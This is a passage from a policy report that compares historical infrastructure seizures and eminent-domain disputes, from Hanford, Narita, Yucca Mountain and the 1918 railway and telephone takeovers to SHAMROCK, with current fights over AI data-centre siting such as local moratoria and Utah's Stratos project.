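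Both sites are still federal land more than eighty years later. Their managers, first the Army and then the Atomic Energy Commission, kept much of the environmental record secret. In 1983 the Energy Department disclosed that the Y-12 plant had lost track of around two million pounds of mercury. In 1986 it published about 19,000 pages of Hanford records, showing that the plants had released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air in the 1940s, including once deliberately in 1949 for a military test. People living downwind had gone almost forty years without knowing. Hanford still has more than 50 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks, and the department expects the clean-up to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

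The takings also made it easier for later governments to use the land. The Energy Department can now offer Oak Ridge for AI data centres without asking a county to rezone it, because the Army took the site in 1942.

### The interstates and the freeway revolts

The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 provided for 41,000 miles of motorway, officially the National System of Interstate and Defense Highways. The federal government paid 90% of the cost. State highway departments chose the routes, subject to federal approval, and used eminent domain to get the land. Defence helped to justify the spending, but planners chose most routes to serve traffic, and in cities they often targeted neighbourhoods they considered slums.

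The programme displaced more than 475,000 households and a million people between 1957 and 1977, according to Transportation Department figures cited by NBC Washington. Most lived in urban areas with low incomes and large minority populations, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that this was often deliberate. Owners received the value of their property, but tenants could lose their homes and get little or nothing. Congress did not give displaced people a general right to relocation payments until the Uniform Relocation Assistance Act, which took effect in January 1971, when most of the system was open.

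Highway building went quickly across open country, but city residents began to organise against it. San Francisco's elected board voted in January 1959 against seven of the ten freeways planned for the city. The vote had force because California's highway department needed the city's agreement to close streets. In 1970 the governor of Massachusetts, Francis Sargent, stopped most new highway building in and around Boston, and he later cancelled a motorway for which the state had already cleared homes. In 1973 Congress let cities exchange some of their interstate money for public transport, so refusing a road no longer meant losing the federal money. Washington, DC, cancelled many of its planned motorways and put money into its metro.

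The value of what the revolts saved is hard to measure. Smart Growth America, a group that campaigns for compact cities, says analysts have rarely measured the wealth, land and business lost to urban highways. It estimates these losses by comparing built and unbuilt routes in Washington and Atlanta. Leaving a road unbuilt also has drawbacks, in traffic and longer journeys, which tend to get less attention.

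#### Overton Park

Planners in Memphis wanted to run Interstate 40 through Overton Park, taking 26 of the city park's 342 acres. Local officials had endorsed the route, but residents and conservation groups objected. They relied on a 1966 federal law that barred the transportation secretary from approving a road through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative.

The secretary, John Volpe, approved the route without explaining why no alternative would do. The lower courts upheld the approval, relying on affidavits that the government's lawyers had prepared for the case. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court sent the case back and held that courts must review the full record that officials had when they made the decision. It also read the rule strictly, holding that cost and convenience could not ordinarily justify a road through a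 park, because parkland would nearly always be the cheaper route.

The ruling didn't forbid the road, but when Volpe reconsidered it in 1973, he could not rule out a prudent alternative, and Tennessee gave up the route in 1981. The residents won because Congress had written a test that a court could apply, and because they could challenge the road in court, which opponents of the Mountain Valley Pipeline largely could not do after 2023.

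### Narita

Japan's cabinet decided in July 1966 to build a second international airport for Tokyo on farmland at Narita, because the existing one was running out of room. It announced the site without first winning over the farmers who lived there. They formed a league to oppose the airport, and radical students joined them. In 1971 the authorities twice took land by force under the expropriation law. The second time, they evicted an elderly woman, Koizumi Yone, from her home, according to the Tokyo Journal. Three police officers died in the fighting that September.

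The airport opened in May 1978, twelve years after the decision, with one of its three planned runways. Shortly before the opening, militants occupied the control tower. According to a 2005 editorial in The Japan Times, thirteen people died over the whole conflict, five of them police officers, and police made thousands of arrests.

The state then found it very difficult to get the land for the second phase. In 1991 the transport minister promised in writing not to take it by force. Talks followed under a retired economist, Mikio Sumiya, and the ministry accepted all three of the opponents' proposals (Japan's Ministry of Transport, *Symposium for Narita Airport Concluded*, 1993). In 1994 a further conference agreed that the parties would settle land acquisition by discussion.

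Some owners changed their minds. A family from one opposition faction wrote to the prime minister and the transport minister in June 1995, and the transport minister replied, expressing regret. The family ended its campaign, and two brothers sold about 5 hectares in 1996 (Japan's Ministry of Transport, *Conclusion of Contract by Brothers of Former Ogawa Faction*, 1996). The second runway opened in April 2002, 36 years after the original decision. It was 320 metres shorter than planned because seven owners of 3.8 hectares would not sell. The operator later extended it in the other direction, which The Japan Times said cost ¥33 billion, compared with ¥19 billion for the original plan.

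#### A return to compulsion

Narita's operator is now adding a third runway and lengthening the second, and it is again struggling to acquire land. In April 2026 it gave up its target of opening the new runway in March 2029 because it did not have all the land, according to Jiji Press' *Narita Airport Operator Abandons Plan to Open New Runway in 2029* (2026). By July it had agreements for about 95% of the area, but the owners of some 53 hectares had not agreed, as Japan Today's *Narita airport operator to start land expropriation process for new runway* reports. The operator therefore decided to use the expropriation law again. Saitama Shimbun's *Narita Compulsory Acquisition, Final Local Briefing* (2026) reports that it held its last briefing for landowners on 11 November and planned to apply for expropriation as early as December.

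This time the prefecture and nine local municipalities agreed to the procedure. Kimie Hatano, a Communist member of parliament, told the transport minister in July that the mayors' agreement was not the same as residents' consent, according to *Stop the Compulsory Taking of Land* (2026), a report in her party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. The minister, Yasushi Kaneko, accepted her account of the government's 1994 promises but replied that the governor and mayors represent the residents. The same disagreement arises when a county approves a data centre over its residents' objections.

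Over thirty years, the operator patiently acquired 95% of the land it wanted without violence. The remaining 5% still mattered, because a farm in the middle of a runway makes it largely unusable. Such holdouts matter less for a data centre, since a developer can usually redraw the campus, but they could matter for the power lines and pipelines that serve it.

### Yucca Mountain and Onkalo

The United States and Finland set out in the early 1980s to bury their spent nuclear fuel deep underground. Both chose a site around the turn of the century, but the United States did so over the host state's veto, while Finland asked the host municipality for consent.

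#### Yucca Mountain: a veto that Congress overrode

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 told the Energy Department to compare several sites. It let the governor or legislature of the chosen state veto the choice, and let Congress override the veto by a simple majority in each chamber. In 1987 Congress cut the comparison short and ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain, a ridge on federal land about 100 miles from Las Vegas. Nevada has no nuclear power plants, and many Nevadans concluded that Congress had chosen their state because it was politically weak.

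President George W. Bush recommended Yucca Mountain as a nuclear waste repository in February 2002, and Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, vetoed the site in April. The House voted 306–117 to override the veto and the Senate followed by 60–39. Bush signed the resolution in July, completing a quick and legally sound override.

It removed only one obstacle. The repository still needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, water rights from Nevada, and money from Congress every year. Nevada's state engineer had already refused permanent water rights. The state also sued, and in 2004 a federal appeals court threw out the radiation standard because it covered only 10,000 years. The Department of Energy did not apply for the licence until 2008. By then Harry Reid, a senator from Nevada, was Senate majority leader, and in 2010 the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application.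 Congress stopped funding the review soon afterwards.

The commission's staff concluded in their final technical report in 2015 that the design met most safety requirements, but they advised against authorising construction, partly because the department still lacked the necessary land and water rights. The licensing proceeding remains suspended, according to the Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects.

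The government has spent nearly $15 billion on the project, according to OKDiario's *America built a nuclear tomb under the Nevada desert* (2026). It has also paid utilities more than $10 billion because it did not start collecting their fuel in 1998 as promised. Its 2026 budget request for nuclear waste disposal was $12 million, mainly to guard and maintain the site, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025).

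The law still names Yucca Mountain, but the Trump administration has begun seeking volunteer states. *After 16 years, DOE resumes search for nuclear waste solution* (Camacho, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Energy Department invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", offering federal support in return for taking waste. Up to fifteen states were seriously interested by March, according to The Washington Times (2026), which adds that the campuses could also house AI data centres. Nevada, still resentful 24 years after the override, refused to take part. The head of its nuclear agency gave the Yucca Mountain project as the chief reason, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nevada has no interest in hosting DOE state lifecycle hub* (2026).

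#### Onkalo: a veto that nobody had to override

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gives the host municipality a veto that neither the government nor parliament can override. Posiva, owned by two nuclear power firms, studied several places and chose Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki. The council approved the site 20–7 in January 2000, and parliament ratified the choice in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

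The project was slow even with consent. Posiva began digging in 2004, got a construction licence in 2015 and applied for an operating licence in December 2021. The ministry first asked the safety regulator for its opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline in stages to June 2026. The government granted the licence in October 2026, the first in the world for a repository of this kind, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva still has tests to finish and has not said when operations will start. It told The European Correspondent that construction has cost about €1 billion so far.

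The delays at Onkalo concerned engineering and safety evidence. No later council or parliament tried to reverse the choice of site, and the project continued through a quarter-century of elections.

#### How far the pair can be trusted

Finland and Yucca Mountain differ in too many other ways to show that Finland succeeded because it asked for local consent. Eurajoki already had nuclear reactors, so its residents knew the industry, worked in it and collected taxes from it. Finland needed room for 6,500 tonnes of spent fuel, while the United States already has more than 100,000 tonnes. Finland's repository also has a single owner funded by the power companies, whereas Yucca Mountain depended on an annual vote in Congress for its funding.

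Nye County, where Yucca Mountain is located, has generally supported the project and the jobs it would bring. The American site therefore also had a willing local host, and it was the state that refused. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that a project is vulnerable if it lacks the consent of a body that can keep obstructing it. In Finland that body was the municipality, and in Nevada it was the state government and the state's senators. For a data centre it could be a county, a state utility regulator or a governor.

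### Speed and durability

| Site | Main reason given | Power used | Time taken | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge and Hanford | War | Federal condemnation | 19 months from order to first reactor at Hanford | Federal land; clean-up continues |
| Interstates | Transport and defence | State eminent domain, mostly federal money | About 36 years to finish the original network | In use; several city routes never built |
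| Narita | Airport capacity | Expropriation law | 12 years to the first runway, 36 to the second | In use; new expropriation in preparation |
| Yucca Mountain | Waste disposal | Congressional override of a state veto | Unopened 24 years after the override | Licensing suspended |
| Onkalo | Waste disposal | None; the municipality agreed | Nearly 27 years from the vote to the operating licence | Licensed, not yet operating |

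Governments that used compulsion reliably got the land or the legal decision, but whether they got a working facility sooner depended on how many other approvals the project needed. The Army needed almost none, while the Energy Department needed several, most of which Nevada could influence.

Overrides were also harder to reverse once a project was built. Narita's first runway is still open, and cities have removed only short stretches of interstate. The projects that failed or shrank were the ones that still needed something from their opponents: land for a second phase, a street closure, a water permit, another year's budget. A data centre built under an override as quickly as Abilene might be in use before its opponents could do much about it, but they would have a better chance of blocking its expansion. AI developers expand often, and a lab that used an override to build in a county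 in 2027 could need the same county's goodwill for a substation in 2029.

### Why these cases cannot settle the question

Famous disputes such as Narita and Yucca Mountain can't show what share of overrides fail, because people remember them for going badly. Few historians write about the thousands of miles of interstate that crossed farmland without a dispute, or about the repository for military waste in New Mexico, which opened in 1999 with strong support from the nearest town. Onkalo is famous because it succeeded, so it can't show how often asking for volunteers works. England also asked for volunteers to host a repository, and that search collapsed in 2013 when Cumbria County Council said no after two borough councils had said yes.

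People accept things in wartime that they might resist in peacetime. The families at Hanford in 1943 had relatives in uniform, and newspapers were under censorship. A rough peacetime comparison came in 1986, when the Energy Department shortlisted Hanford for the waste repository that later went to Nevada. Washington State's voters backed their officials' challenge to the selection by a large majority. Unless a war had begun, an American president who invoked the race with China to justify a data centre would face conditions closer to those of 1986 than of 1943.

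Data centres also do different kinds of harm. A campus on farmland may displace a handful of families or none, and no one has to guard it for 100,000 years. Consent should therefore be easier to obtain than it was in Nevada, and the harm the interstates did to people is a poor guide to what a data centre would do.

Delay harms a data centre more than a spent fuel repository because computing equipment has a short life. Spent fuel can sit in steel casks for decades while politicians argue, which costs money, but the repository would still be needed. A hall designed around this year's chips cannot wait that long, and its developer would probably leave after two or three years of litigation. Opponents of a data centre may therefore win through delay alone, which also gives an impatient government a stronger reason to use an override.

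## What happened to earlier companies that ran strategic infrastructure

American governments have repeatedly depended on infrastructure that private companies owned or knew how to run. The federal government took over the railways and the telephone network during the First World War, and President Truman tried to take over the steel mills in 1952. More often, officials left companies in charge and influenced them through regulation, contracts, secrecy rules or private requests. Some companies lost control of their business for a time, and others gained guaranteed income or protection from competition.

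### The railways: federal operation at a guaranteed income

President Wilson took over most US railways at the end of December 1917, when freight for the war in Europe had jammed the eastern ports. He relied on a 1916 law that let the president take possession of transport systems in wartime. The government ran the railways while shareholders continued to own the companies.

The U.S. Congress (1918) set the terms three months later in the Federal Control Act. Each railway could receive a yearly payment of up to its average operating income for the three years to June 1917. The government kept any income above that and covered any shortfall. It also had to return the property in about the same state of repair. A company that rejected the government's offer could go before three referees and then to the Court of Claims.

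The companies gave up most of their important decisions. The president could set fares and freight rates, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, could review them only after they took effect. A railway needed his approval to issue shares or raise its dividend. He could order a railway to build an extension and charge it for the work, though the railway could claim compensation for any loss. Anyone who knowingly obstructed federal operation risked two years in prison.

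Ordinary law still applied in other respects. Customers could sue a railway, and the railway could not defend itself by claiming to be part of the federal government. States kept their taxes and most of their regulations, except where these affected troops, war supplies or the sale of securities.

The act required the government to return the railways within 21 months of the exchange of ratifications of the peace treaty. The Senate never ratified the treaty, so Congress had to change the conditions for their return, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. Owners got their railways back in March 1920, nearly sixteen months after the fighting ended.

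The railway companies also faced tighter regulation. *USRA and Utah Railroads*, a railway history page, explains that they now needed federal permission to build or close lines, and had to hand over some of their earnings above 6% to help weaker railways. Few had much to hand over at first, because the industry was earning only about 3%.

### The telephones: the managers stay in place

Congress had a weaker case for taking over the telephones. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) recounts that supporters of the resolution admitted there was no emergency and asked for the power as a precaution. Wilson indicated he would use it only if telegraph workers went on strike. He signed the resolution on 16 July 1918 and used the power six days later, although the workers had not gone on strike.

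The postmaster general, Albert Burleson, had wanted public ownership for years, but his department didn't know how to run a telephone network. He told the managers of all the companies to carry on as before, and later handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. Theodore Vail, president of the dominant company, AT&T, became his confidential adviser. An AT&T vice-president later testified that Burleson had not interfered in the company's operations.

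AT&T did well financially. Burleson agreed to maintain its dividend of $8 a share, pay its taxes and cover its operating losses. He also approved rate increases worth roughly $50 million. State regulators won injunctions against some of the increases. The Supreme Court overturned those injunctions in June 1919, ruling that the war power let the federal government set even local telephone rates. The government still had to make up a deficit. Purple Motes' *Government takeover of all telephone systems* puts AT&T's compensation at $9.2 million, equal to 13% of its other income for 1919.

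The takeover also relaxed an antitrust restriction. To avoid a break-up and a government takeover, AT&T had agreed in a 1913 settlement to stop buying competing telephone companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. Burleson wanted a single national system, so he encouraged mergers and approved 34 of them.

The Commercial Cable Company, which ran telegraph cables under the Atlantic, disagreed with Burleson and fared much worse than AT&T. It refused to combine its operations with those of its rival, Western Union. Burleson first put Western Union's president in charge of the cables. In March 1919, four months after the armistice, he removed Commercial Cable's officers, directors and owners from any supervisory role and installed a manager of his choice. AT&T's apparent independence had therefore depended on Vail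 and Burleson wanting much the same thing.

By the summer of 1919 hardly anyone wanted federal control to continue. Customers resented the higher rates, and state regulators wanted their powers back. The unions had learned that Burleson considered strikes against the government illegitimate. The companies lobbied hard for the return of their property and got it back at midnight on 31 July. Janson and Yoo conclude that governments struggle to oversee industries that change quickly and constantly need new capital, a description that also fits frontier compute.

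### The steel mills: a seizure without a statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike over a new contract. A few hours before the deadline, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three on 2 June, less than eight weeks after the order.

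The majority opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, holds that President Truman's power to seize the steel mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government admitted that it had not followed either of the two statutes that allowed seizures. One was the Defense Production Act (DPA), whose procedure the government called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress had also considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle strikes in 1947. The majority rejected the argument that Truman's command of the armed forces entitled him to take over factories at home.

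Courts now rely more on a separate opinion by one of the justices in the majority, Robert Jackson. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- If Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest and a challenger will find it very hard to win.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
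- If the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". A court can uphold the action only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the category of actions that go against the will of Congress. Congress had already allowed the government to seize a plant that failed to fill compulsory government orders, to condemn property, and to use the 1947 labour law to delay a strike, but Truman had used none of these methods. Jackson also rejected the argument that a president gains power over domestic industry by sending troops abroad. He suspected the framers of the Constitution had worried that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

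*Youngstown* protects companies mainly when the president acts without Congress's support. Statutes authorized Wilson's takeovers, so they would have fallen into the category where Jackson considered presidential power strongest. Congress has since let the DPA's seizure powers lapse, but the Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. That law refers to "articles or materials", so it is unclear whether it covers computing or access to an AI model.

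### AT&T: military support for a monopoly

After the First World War, AT&T grew into a regulated monopoly. Congress made telephone mergers easier in 1921, and from 1934 the Federal Communications Commission supervised interstate rates. AT&T accepted price controls and a duty to serve the public, and in return faced very little competition.

AT&T became an important military supplier. In 1949 its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, agreed to run Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, without profit. That same year, the Justice Department sued to make AT&T sell Western Electric.

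The Defense Department took AT&T's side. In 1953 Justice Department officials suggested privately that they would drop the demand for a sale if AT&T gave them a way to save face, according to History of Computer Communications. That July, the defence secretary wrote to the attorney general that breaking up the company would endanger defence work. Congressional investigators later found that AT&T had supplied the draft of his letter.

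The case ended in 1956 with a settlement that let AT&T keep Western Electric. The letter's influence is hard to judge because the Justice Department was already looking for a way to end the case. In the settlement, AT&T agreed to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications, with an exception for government work, and to license its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared inventions that built on those patents with inventions that built on similar patents from other companies. It found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications, the field in which AT&T kept its monopoly.

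The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. In 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and his deputy urged it to drop the case, arguing that military communications depended on a single national network. This time the head of the antitrust division, William Baxter, refused. The two sides agreed in January 1982 to separate the local telephone companies from AT&T, and a federal judge approved the settlement that August in *United States of America v. Western Electric Company, Inc* (1982). The separation took effect in 1984.

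Military planners had to adapt to the break-up of AT&T. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983), a study for the National Defense University, treated the break-up as a problem for military command and control. The settlement required the local companies to set up a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, which solved part of the problem. AT&T's value to the military had helped it resist a break-up in the 1950s but did not protect it permanently.

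### SHAMROCK: cooperation without a law

In August 1945, with wartime censorship about to end, Army officers asked three telegraph companies to keep giving them copies of foreign governments' messages. The arrangement, code-named SHAMROCK, lasted until May 1975. The main account is the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a 1976 report by senators who investigated the intelligence agencies.

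An official at one of the companies, ITT, firmly refused at first. The officers then got agreement from Western Union, went back to ITT and suggested that ITT would not want to be the only company that failed to cooperate. ITT agreed within the day. The companies' own lawyers advised against taking part, so the executives asked for the attorney general's assurance that he would protect them.

The companies were still asking for assurances in 1947. The defence secretary, James Forrestal, promised ITT and the third company, RCA, that the government would not prosecute them, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In 1948 his officials tried to get the law changed. A Senate committee approved an amendment in a closed session, but not unanimously, and the officials dropped it because they did not want a public debate. The companies received new assurances in 1949. As far as the Church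 Committee could discover, they never asked again, although SHAMROCK continued for another 26 years.

The National Security Agency (NSA) took over the programme in 1952. RCA and ITT gave the agency almost all their international traffic, including ordinary customers' telegrams. When they switched to magnetic tape in the 1960s, the NSA could search the messages by computer for names on its "watch lists", which came to include Americans active in the civil rights and anti-war movements. In the programme's last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. None of the companies asked what the agency was extracting, and they apparently believed it was only foreign traffic.

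Both the companies and the NSA denied that the companies had received money or favours. There is little written evidence, partly because the companies had decided at the outset not to keep documents, the Church Committee (1975) heard. Very few employees knew about the arrangement. Western Union International, which had taken over Western Union's overseas business, stopped providing copies in 1972 after its executives discovered the practice, and the committee's report mentions no retaliation. A company could therefore withdraw, but only if someone senior knew about the arrangement.

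Congressional investigations also caused trouble for companies. In 1976 a House subcommittee demanded AT&T's records of government requests for warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. Judge Leventhal (1976) described the case as a "portentous clash" between the executive and legislative branches, and the appeals court told both to negotiate. Two years later Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required court orders for much of this surveillance and protected companies from lawsuits for obeying those orders. The telegraph companies had wanted such protection since 1945.

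### Nuclear plants: private skill and public property

The government owned the plants that made material for nuclear weapons but hired companies to run them. The chemical company Du Pont built and operated Hanford during the war for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government agreed to cover its liabilities. General Electric replaced Du Pont in 1946, and the government built it a nuclear research laboratory in New York State as part of the deal.

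The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put these plants under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and banned private ownership of the material. It also made information about nuclear weapons and the production of their material secret from the moment anyone created it, whereas officials normally have to classify a document before it becomes secret. In principle, this covered ideas that a scientist developed privately without government money. The rule still exists, though courts have rarely tested its use against private citizens. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere.

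Contractors that ran plants for the US Atomic Energy Commission kept their other businesses and could leave when a contract ended. The commission decided what the plants made, paid for the equipment and controlled who could work there through security clearances.

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence, but the risk of an accident put off investors and insurers. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability at $560 million per accident, and the government promised to pay up to $500 million of that. The Act also covered the Atomic Energy Commission's contractors. Because of the cap, people living near a plant might not recover their full losses after a very large accident.

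For two decades, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote the nuclear power industry and regulate its safety. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency's approach to environmental review made "a mockery" of the law. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research and weapons work to another agency.

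### What changes when a lab rents its compute

Most frontier labs rent much of their compute, so the nearest historical equivalent may differ for the lab and the company that owns the chips.

| Case | Form of control | Protection for the company | Resemblance to a lab that rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Seizure under a statute | Income at the pre-war average | Weak; closer for the owner of the site |
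| Telephones | Seizure, with managers left in place | Dividend, higher rates, cover for losses | Moderate; officials needed the managers' skills |
| Steel | Seizure by presidential order | None from the government; the owners won in court | Weak; the lab may have no plant to seize |
| AT&T | Regulated monopoly | Little competition; military support against a break-up | Weak; labs compete with each other |
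| SHAMROCK | Secret, informal cooperation | Promises not to prosecute | Strong for cloud companies; the lab is more like their customer |
| Nuclear plants | Contracting and secrecy | Costs paid; liability covered or capped | Strong in one respect; the operator doesn't own the plant |

If the government seized the Abilene campus, Oracle would lose control of its chips, Crusoe would lose control of its buildings, and OpenAI would lose the use of both. OpenAI could try to move its work to other data centers, an option a seized railway did not have. The government would not acquire OpenAI's researchers along with the machines, so it would probably need the company's cooperation, much as Postmaster General Burleson needed the cooperation of AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, when the government took over the telephone system in 1918.

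The railways' compensation formula, a three-year average of income, would work badly for a frontier AI site. Builders began clearing land at Abilene in May 2024, so the average there would include many months when there was nothing to sell. The 1918 act let the president agree on a different sum where "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made the average plainly unfair, and almost every frontier site would need that exception.

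Under SHAMROCK, the telegraph companies gave the government their customers' messages without telling the customers. A lab that trains models on a cloud company's machines could face a similar risk, because it might not know if officials had asked the company for access. Encryption and contract terms can reduce this risk, but the lab still has to rely partly on the hardware's owner. A lab with its own data centre would at least receive the request itself.

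Labs also have a weaker bargaining position than AT&T had, because the government had no other national telephone network to use. Commercial Cable is a closer comparison. When it refused to cooperate, Burleson gave its work to a capable rival. A lab that objects to a particular military use, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, could lose work the same way if a competitor will accept the contract.

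## Data-centre disputes since 2025

Axios counted 173 new data-centre moratoria in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. Residents worry about electricity prices, water and noise, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026). Most of these disputes have little to do with national security. In a few places, though, a state or federal body has helped move the decision away from local government, sometimes citing defence. The largest project in these places is Stratos, in Utah.

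### How much local refusal there is

By early October 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or ban on data centres, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). That is a little over 1% of the roughly 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships in the United States, but the number has grown fast. At the end of June, the total since 2023 was just over 300, according to Chang's *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (2026). Most of those were passed in 2026, and they were concentrated in the Midwest and the South.

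Georgia is among the states with the most local moratoriums on data centres. A Georgia Tech tracker found that almost 40 local governments there had approved some form of moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The National League of Cities keeps a separate tracker that also includes proposals, so the two trackers' results differ. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction.

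These counts don't measure how many data centres the moratoria have stopped. A moratorium stops nothing in a county where no developer wanted to build, and some moratoria exempt projects already under way. Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by the security firm 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025, more than the $64 billion it had found in its earlier research. The $98 billion figure predates most of the moratoria and combines cancelled projects with delayed ones. Developers' announced budgets are also often optimistic.

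Construction has continued on a large scale during the wave of moratoria, and the largest sites have kept growing at the pace Epoch AI measured. Developers can still find places willing to host them, or build on land where they already have permission. The moratoria may have more effect on sites planned for 2028 than on those opening now.

Moratoria also differ in how officials use the time. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials use it to gather data, make information public and bring legislators, companies and residents together. Some localities just want to keep developers out, and a permanent ban would be more honest in those cases.

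### Statewide pauses

The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* reports that fourteen states had considered a data-centre moratorium by June 2026. WilmerHale found that legislators in six states had introduced ten bills similar to Senator Sanders's proposal for a national moratorium. Very few of these efforts have produced a moratorium that is in force.

Maine's legislature passed a bill in April 2026 that would have stopped new data centres above 20 MW until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills supported a pause but vetoed the bill because it had no exception for a locally backed project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay.

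New York's governor went further and imposed a temporary statewide moratorium. Aton reported in August that governors and lawmakers elsewhere were hesitant to follow. A statewide pause has a stronger legal basis than a local one, because counties get their planning powers from the state. It also overrides any town that wants a data centre. Counties make the same objection about local control to West Virginia's law, which overrides those that oppose data centres.

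In May 2026, commissioners in Hill County, Texas, approved a one-year moratorium on new data centres in unincorporated areas (land outside any city) after residents raised concerns about health and safety. Texas counties have no general zoning power, so a developer who sued would have a stronger argument in Texas than in most states.

### Stratos: a military authority and a county in Utah

O'Leary Digital, a company co-founded by the Canadian businessman and television investor Kevin O'Leary, wants to build a data-centre campus called Stratos in the Hansel Valley, north of the Great Salt Lake in Box Elder County. The campus would run on its own gas-fired power station, which could eventually generate up to 9 GW, almost half the combined power of all the sites Epoch AI tracks.

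#### What MIDA replaces

The project reached the county through the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body that the Utah legislature created in 2007. Hill Air Force Base had recently survived a round of base closures, and legislators wanted to develop underused military land and protect defence jobs. They have since widened MIDA's role to include large economic projects elsewhere, according to Utah Public Radio's *How Utah policy changes cleared a path for Stratos data center project*.

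Inside its project areas, MIDA can levy taxes, issue bonds and decide how land is used. Jerry Stevenson, a state senator on its board, said that "anything that a city can do, MIDA could do" (Knox and Cabrera, 2026, *5 things to know about MIDA*). The governor appoints five of the board's seven voting members, and the Senate president and the House speaker appoint one each.

Utah Citizens' Counsel's *Power, Water, and Preemption* explains that under MIDA a county loses its usual zoning veto and instead negotiates an agreement with another public body. For Stratos, the agreement covers services and revenue sharing. County staff and a local landowner will sit on a committee that reviews the design.

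MIDA removes the local planning obstacle, but state environmental agencies keep their powers. The developer still needs an air permit, approval for drinking water systems, permits for any wastewater discharge, and a decision on water rights.

#### Why the county had to agree, and why it felt it had no choice

State law requires local consent when a MIDA project includes non-military land. Stratos covered about 40,000 acres of private land, according to MIDA's board minutes, and all the owners had agreed to take part. The board approved the project area on 24 April 2026. On 4 May, the three county commissioners voted for it at the county fairgrounds while hundreds of people booed.

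One of the three, Lee Perry, explained the vote in KUER's *Box Elder's commissioners felt their hands were tied*. The land was private, already under contract and had water rights, and the county had never zoned it. Perry said the developer could therefore have taken building plans straight to the county's building official, who would have had 21 days to decide and could have rejected them only on safety grounds. By agreeing to the MIDA deal, the county at least got money for fire and ambulance services and a bigger share of tax.

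The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that O'Leary Digital would have gone ahead without MIDA's bonds and tax arrangements, which a project of this size might have needed. The county could also have tried a moratorium in April, similar to the 180-day one on data centres that it adopted in June, which exempted Stratos. The developer had not applied for any building permits by April, though it might have sued.

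There was little time to work this out. *County commissioners had two meetings about Stratos data center* (Carlisle, 2026) reports that a MIDA employee emailed the commissioners on 26 March, and that they had two meetings about the project before the public heard of it. Perry says the commissioners were among the last to know. O'Leary had been talking to state officials since at least 8 January. Two residents interviewed in WNYC's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center* learned of the plan about two weeks before the vote, and the commissioners took no public comments at the meeting where they voted.

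#### The security argument

MIDA's director, Paul Morris, said the governor's economic development office referred Stratos to MIDA in January after identifying a military use for it. The Utah Governor's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the under secretary of the Air Force had asked MIDA to find places for independent energy and computing power. It describes the campus as supporting "mission-critical defense operations" and cites federal executive orders on energy and critical infrastructure. MIDA also pointed to a link with the Utah Test and Training Range, a military site in the same part of the state. Governor Spencer Cox called AI data centres a national security obligation.

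The Air Force's request is the most specific part of this case, but it was a request to look for sites, not a contract, and the state's explanation names no military unit that would use the campus. On 24 April, O'Leary gave MIDA's board a more commercial reason for the hurry. "It's a competition," O'Leary said, with other campuses under development and tenants "knocking on our door", according to FOX 13 News Utah's *Box Elder Accountability Referendum seeks to gather signatures*.

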